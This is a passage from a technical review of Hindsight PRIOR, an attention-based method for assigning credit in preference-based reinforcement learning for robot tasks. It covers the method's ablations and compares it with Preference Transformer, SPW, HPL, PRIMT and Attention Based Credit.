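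Human errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly over the pairs. A person will mix up two similar segments more often than a clear success and a clear failure, and may repeat the same kind of mistake, such as always marking down clumsy but effective movements. The reward network can average out random errors more easily than consistent ones.

### What produces the gain

Hindsight PRIOR is based on the idea that people judge a behaviour by a few important moments. In these experiments, however, a program supplied the labels by adding up the target reward over all 50 steps, giving each step equal weight. A match between the world model's attention and human attention therefore can't explain the gains. At most, the attention weights helped the reward network recover how the hand-coded reward varies within a segment.

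Verma and Metcalf ran several ablations, experiments that change or replace one part of a method to see how much it matters. They report the results as learning curves, without the summary scores used in the main comparison, so it is harder to tell exactly how large the differences are.

One possibility is that any extra loss of this form would help. To check, they replaced the attention weights with uniform ones, giving each of the $T$ steps in a segment a weight of $1/T$. The auxiliary loss then becomes the variance of the predicted rewards within the segment:

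$$\mathcal{L}_{uniform} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \hat r(s_t, a_t) - \frac{\hat G}{T} \right)^2$$

This version did about as well as PEBBLE, and slightly better in some cases, but worse than Hindsight PRIOR. Smoothing the rewards is therefore not enough to produce the gain.

The uniform loss may have had little to change. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the rewards that ordinary preference learning assigned within segments of MetaWorld's box-closing task and found them almost flat. They used a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so PEBBLE's rewards may differ. But if PEBBLE's rewards are similarly flat, pulling them towards their average would hardly alter them, and the uniform version would behave much like PEBBLE.

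Another possibility is that the reward network benefits from any information about how the environment works. Verma and Metcalf tested this by replacing the auxiliary loss with one that doesn't divide the return among the steps. The new loss is based on bisimulation, the idea that two states are alike if they earn similar rewards and lead to similar next states. It trains the reward network to represent such states similarly and, through an extra output, to predict the representation of the next state.

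The bisimulation version learned better than PEBBLE but worse than Hindsight PRIOR. Verma and Metcalf describe the improvement over PEBBLE as marginal in the appendix, and they conclude that knowledge of the environment explains only part of Hindsight PRIOR's gain. This is reasonable, although bisimulation is only one way to supply such knowledge, and another might have worked better.

Verma and Metcalf also tried segments of 200 steps instead of 50. Hindsight PRIOR performed consistently at both lengths, so the world model can handle longer segments, but PEBBLE followed a similar trend. If Hindsight PRIOR's advantage comes from better credit assignment, one might expect its lead over PEBBLE to grow with segment length, because the credit has to be divided among more steps. They don't report that it did. A longer segment also gives the judge more behaviour to compare, which may have made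 up for the added difficulty of assigning credit.

Combining Hindsight PRIOR with SURF beat PEBBLE and SURF alone but gave no real gain over Hindsight PRIOR alone. SURF's extra labels and the attention-based targets may help with the same weakness, a reward network with too little data. The agents may also already have been close to the best they could do on the task. Hindsight PRIOR still needs the judge, since the agent learned nothing with a very large $\lambda$.

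The most informative ablation may be the one that rescales the attention weights. Verma and Metcalf wanted to know whether moving the weights further from uniform would help. They stretched the weights of each segment so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1, and then applied a softmax:

$$\hat\alpha_t = \text{softmax}\left( \frac{\alpha_t - \alpha_{min}}{\alpha_{max} - \alpha_{min}} \right)$$

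This version performed about as well as the original, and they concluded that the raw weights need no such processing.

The formula also limits how far the new weights can be from uniform, which Verma and Metcalf do not discuss. After stretching, the softmax turns the largest value into $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and the smallest into $e^0 = 1$, before dividing by the sum. The most important step can therefore never get more than 2.72 times the weight of the least important one. In a segment of 50 steps, a single step gets the most when all the others are at the minimum:

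$$\hat\alpha_{max} = \frac{e}{e + 49} \approx 0.053$$

Uniform weights would give each step 2% of the return, and the rescaled weights give a step at most about 5%. If 60% of the world model's attention fell on the moment a robot grasps a handle, rescaling would cut that step's share to about 5%. Rescaling makes the weights less uniform only if they were nearly uniform before.

Performance still held up. The raw weights may already have been quite even, as De Dios Allegue and colleagues would expect of standard attention in a world model. If they were uneven, the method doesn't depend much on how strongly it favours the important steps. Either way, a mild preference for some steps seems to be enough, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a few decisive moments deserve most of the credit.

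If a mild preference is enough, it matters whether attention has to supply it. Verma and Metcalf did not try random weights, which would test whether any uneven division of the return helps, or weights that rise towards the end of the segment. When a robot gets steadily closer to its goal, later steps often earn more of the target reward, so a fixed rising pattern could push the rewards in the right direction without a world model. If the world model's attention also favours recent steps, part of the gain could come from a step's position in the segment, regardless of what happens in it.

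## How does it compare with other ways of assigning credit?

Methods of assigning credit differ in where they get information about which steps matter and where they use it. Hindsight PRIOR gets it from a world model and uses it in an extra loss for the reward network. Other methods get it from the labels themselves, an expert's demonstration, the later part of the segment or a large language model. Some use it in the formula that predicts preferences, and others use it only when training the policy.

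### Weights inside the preference formula

The usual Bradley–Terry model adds up the rewards in a segment, so every step counts equally. *Preference Transformer* (2023) replaces this with a weighted sum, where $w_t$ is the weight of step $t$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \sum_t w_t^A \hat r_t^A}{\exp \sum_t w_t^A \hat r_t^A + \exp \sum_t w_t^B \hat r_t^B}$$

A transformer produces both the rewards and the weights. Some of its layers let each step draw only on earlier steps, and others draw on the whole segment. This method needs no input besides the labels, and its weights can reflect what a particular judge cares about, which a world model's attention can't. But the same few labels have to determine both the weights and the rewards.

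Results for Preference Transformer are mixed. Gao, Shi and colleagues tested it on eight MetaWorld tasks with 200 labels each, and it averaged 39% success, compared with 42% for a plain reward network. Taranovic and colleagues used 500 labels on ten MetaWorld tasks and found a small advantage, 73.5% against 70.7% for a simpler method that also scores single steps. Verma and Metcalf object that Preference Transformer makes the reward function more complex and ties it to one type of network. Hindsight PRIOR keeps the world model separate, so the reward network can take any form.

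Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW), the method of Gao, Shi and colleagues, uses the same weighted sum but gets the weights from an expert demonstration. For each step of a labelled segment, SPW finds the most similar state and action in the demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ to it. A softmax turns the distances into weights that sum to 1:

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t / \tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(-d_k / \tau)}$$

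The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the steps closest to the expert's. The weights measure how much a step resembles good behaviour, which can differ from how much it matters to the preference. If a robot drops a glass, that step may decide the preference, but it would get little weight because the expert never does it.

With one demonstration and 200 labels per task, SPW averaged 69% success on the eight tasks. The demonstration gives it information that label-only methods lack, so the comparison with them is uneven. But D-REX, which used the same demonstration to create additional preference pairs, averaged only 45%. SPW also did clearly worse when Gao, Shi and colleagues made all the weights equal, so the gain depends on the weights and not just on having a demonstration.

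### A direct test of return redistribution

Gao, Shi and colleagues also built a version of SPW that puts its weights into Hindsight PRIOR's redistribution loss instead of the preference formula. Both versions use the same weights, so comparing them tests return redistribution separately from whether attention finds the right steps.

They ran it on three MetaWorld tasks, using recorded behaviour and five random seeds. The table also includes their results for the plain reward network, which they reported separately. All figures are percentage success rates.

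| Labels | Task | Plain reward network | Redistribution | Weighted sum (SPW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Sweep | 40.4 | 39.2 | 50.0 |
| 100 | Handle-pull | 30.0 | 31.2 | 50.4 |
| 100 | Dial-turn | 34.0 | 34.4 | 46.4 |
| 200 | Sweep | 23.2 | 36.8 | 74.8 |
| 200 | Handle-pull | 27.4 | 32.8 | 59.0 |
| 200 | Dial-turn | 44.0 | 38.4 | 48.4 |

The weighted sum beat redistribution in every comparison. With 200 labels, its lead was large compared with the variation between seeds on sweep and handle-pull, but not on dial-turn. With 100 labels, redistribution did about as well as the plain network. With 200, it was ahead on two tasks and behind on the third, but none of these differences was large enough to rule out chance.

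The standard deviations across seeds range from 6 to 29 percentage points. The plain network did worse on sweep with more labels, which is probably noise. The handle-pull figures for 100 labels also need caution, because the redistribution result matches an unrelated method's result in another table, including the standard deviation, and SPW's score appears elsewhere as 53.2.

Gao, Shi and colleagues suggest that redistribution did worse because its extra loss can conflict with the preference loss. They did not test this explanation, but the formula shows how a conflict could arise. Suppose the same grasp appears in two segments, each with a predicted return of 1. In the first, the grasp is the only step that resembles the expert's behaviour, so its weight and target are both 0.6. In the second, all 50 steps resemble the expert's behaviour equally, so the grasp's target is 0.02. A reward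 function that depends only on the current state and action can't match both targets. The same problem can arise with attention weights, since they also sum to 1 within each segment.

Unlike SPW, redistribution also depends on the overall level of the rewards. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves SPW's predictions unchanged, because the weights in each segment sum to 1. If the predicted return is negative, redistribution gives the lowest targets to the steps that most resemble the expert's. This suits attention weights, which are meant to mark importance, but not weights that mark good behaviour. The test may therefore underestimate how well redistribution works with attention.

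The settings also differ, because Gao, Shi and colleagues learned from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, while Hindsight PRIOR keeps collecting labels as the agent improves. Verma and Metcalf used at least 400 labels on each MetaWorld task. The main text of the SPW paper doesn't give the strength of the extra loss, which can matter a great deal. The results suggest that good importance weights may help more inside the preference formula than as targets for redistribution, but they don't refute the gains that Verma and Metcalf reported.

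The same study shows what goes wrong without credit assignment. Besides box-closing, where the learned rewards were nearly flat, Gao, Shi and colleagues examined a task where the robot unplugs a peg. More than 40% of the steps had a true reward below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the plain network gave most steps a reward of around 0.4 to 0.5. The preference loss separates two segments more and more weakly as the better one's return pulls ahead, though the study argues that it stops once that return is higher. Over a 50-step segment, an average difference of 0.06 per step adds up to a return gap of 3, which gives a predicted preference of 95%. The network can therefore fit the labels well with rewards that hardly vary within a segment.

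With 200 labels from experienced human annotators for each task, SPW reached 70% success on sweeping an object into a hole and 56% on closing a box, compared with 39% and 19% for Preference Transformer. This trial did not include redistribution, so it doesn't show how Hindsight PRIOR's loss would perform with human labels.

### Rewards that depend on what happens next

*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different mistake in assigning credit, which is to reward a bad decision because it happened to turn out well. For example, buying a lottery ticket is a bad bet even if the ticket wins.

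Their method, Hindsight Preference Learning (HPL), has a name similar to Hindsight PRIOR's but doesn't estimate importance weights. It works in three steps:

1. A network learns from unlabelled behaviour to compress the next few steps of a segment into a short code.
2. The reward network learns from the labels, with this code as an input alongside the current state and action. It can then give the same action different rewards depending on how things turned out.
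3. Before policy training, HPL averages the reward of each action over the outcomes that are likely to follow it.

The averaging requires a large set of unlabelled behaviour to show how often each outcome occurs.

Gao, Fang and colleagues illustrate this with a small gambling problem. A risky action leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state and is better on average. In the labelled pairs, however, the risky action leads to the good state more often than the bad one. In 500 runs, both HPL and ordinary preference learning predicted every label correctly. But ordinary learning gave the risky action too high a reward in almost half the runs, while HPL consistently rated the safe action higher.

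Hindsight PRIOR has no comparable correction for luck. If the world model attends to the gamble, redistribution raises the gamble's reward in segments with a positive predicted return and lowers it in segments with a negative one. The net effect depends on how often each outcome appears among the labelled segments, not on its true probability.

HPL did especially well on a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen. Using human labels and data from human demonstrations, it scored 70.9, compared with 14.1 for the plain reward network and 11.2 for Preference Transformer. An agent trained on the true reward scored 78.5. However, the plain network did better than HPL on one of the four walking and hopping datasets. Gao, Fang and colleagues did not test Hindsight PRIOR. They describe it as using a weighted sum of rewards, like Preference Transformer, but Hindsight PRIOR's preference formula uses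 the ordinary sum.

### Changing one moment to see whether it matters

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human judge with foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT-4o. A language model evaluates the robot's movements from lists of numbers, a vision-language model evaluates them from selected images, and the system combines their outputs into a label.

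PRIMT also uses the language model to assign credit. The model picks a decisive moment in the preferred segment and writes a slightly worse version, for example by making the robot hesitate before it grasps a cube. The rest of the segment stays almost the same. If the language model still prefers the original, the pair goes into the training data with an extra loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{edit} = \sum_{t \in E} \log\left(1 + e^{\hat r'_t - \hat r_t}\right) + \sum_{t \notin E} \left(\hat r_t - \hat r'_t\right)^2$$

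Here $E$ is the set of edited steps, $\hat r_t$ is the reward in the original and $\hat r'_t$ is the reward in the altered copy. The first term pushes the original's reward above the copy's at the edited steps, and the second keeps the two rewards equal at all other steps. The door example has a similar comparison between pulling the handle and continuing to hold it, where the two segments differ in only one step.

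Wang and colleagues used $R^2$ to measure how well the learned rewards matched the true ones. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average. On door-open, PRIMT scored 0.64. Without the altered segments it scored 0.15, and with them but without the extra loss it scored −1.19. Removing either also lowered the final success rate on both tasks in this test.

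The same language model chooses the moment, edits it and judges the result, so a mistake about what matters can affect all three steps. The edits may also be unrealistic, because a late grasp would normally change what happens afterwards. Wang and colleagues put the average cost of PRIMT's models at about $80 to $124, depending on the group of tasks, compared with an estimated $1,000 to $2,000 for 20,000 human labels on one task. But PRIMT's labels reflect the models' preferences, which is a drawback when the aim is to learn what a particular person wants.

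### Assigning credit during policy training

Attention Based Credit leaves the learned reward model unchanged and uses its attention to train the policy. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) designed it for language models in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Usually, a reward model reads a complete reply and gives it a single score. The language model writes the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so training has to determine which tokens earned the score.

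The reward model is itself a transformer. Attention Based Credit divides the model's score for a reply among the tokens in proportion to the attention weights in the model's last layer. If a reply scores 2 and a token has 30% of the attention, that token gets a reward of 0.6. This needs no extra data and almost no extra computation.

Like Hindsight PRIOR, Chan and colleagues' method uses attention to redistribute a return, but its attention comes from a model trained to predict human preferences. That attention is therefore more likely to reflect what matters to the judge than attention from a model trained to predict the next state. The method also fixes the score before dividing it. Chan and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same because the shares add up to the original score. Hindsight PRIOR lacks this guarantee.

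Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training in three settings. But their method only spreads out the reward model's score, so it can't correct a model that has learned the wrong preferences. It also solves a problem that most robot PbRL methods don't have. Their reward networks already give every step a reward, though those rewards may be wrong.

Taranovic and colleagues avoid relying on those single-step rewards. They argue that credit assignment is poor because the network learns from comparisons of whole segments, but policy training uses its scores for single steps. In their method, PAWS, the policy learns to imitate recorded actions, and a segment's total score determines how strongly the policy imitates all the actions in it.

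In one experiment, they isolated this mismatch by training a scoring network once on 64-step segments and then using its total scores over shorter and shorter stretches to train policies. The average success rate fell from 78.2% with 64 steps to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8. The network was the same each time, so the drop came from how they used its scores.

PAWS also did well with human labels. Ten people each made 50 comparisons on two tasks. On door-open, the two versions of PAWS reached 82% and 86% success, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer. On button-press, the difference was only one or two percentage points.

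PAWS treats all the actions in a segment alike, so it can't encourage a good grasp while discouraging a clumsy movement just after it. Hindsight PRIOR tries to distinguish between such actions. It also trains its policy with SAC, which needs a reward for every step, so it can't simply switch to segment totals.

### Has anyone tested Hindsight PRIOR since?

Later papers cite Hindsight PRIOR more often than they test it. Taranovic and colleagues say it addresses credit assignment but needs online interaction and much more data, and they leave it out of their experiments. Wang and colleagues also cite it without running it, even though their method, PRIMT, builds on PEBBLE as Hindsight PRIOR does.

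Recent work on online PbRL mostly compares against older methods. *SENIOR* (2025), which proposes new ways to select queries and explore, compares its method with PEBBLE, MRN, RUNE, RUNE combined with MRN, and QPA. Three of its six MetaWorld tasks (window-open, door-open and door-unlock) are also among Verma and Metcalf's. *Residual Reward Models* builds on PEBBLE and compares with SURF and MRN. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for PEBBLE and RUNE. In research on recorded data, Yang and colleagues compare their method with five others, none of which is Hindsight PRIOR.

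No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to run the full method as a baseline, although Verma and Metcalf released their code. The SPW experiment comes closest, but it tests only the redistribution loss.

Independent runs would be useful because results in this field vary widely. In the 2026 noise study, PEBBLE's return on sweep-into with 10% random label errors averaged 850, with a standard deviation of 934. *Residual Reward Models* uses ten seeds per task, twice as many as Verma and Metcalf, and averages only the middle half of the runs to limit the effect of outliers.
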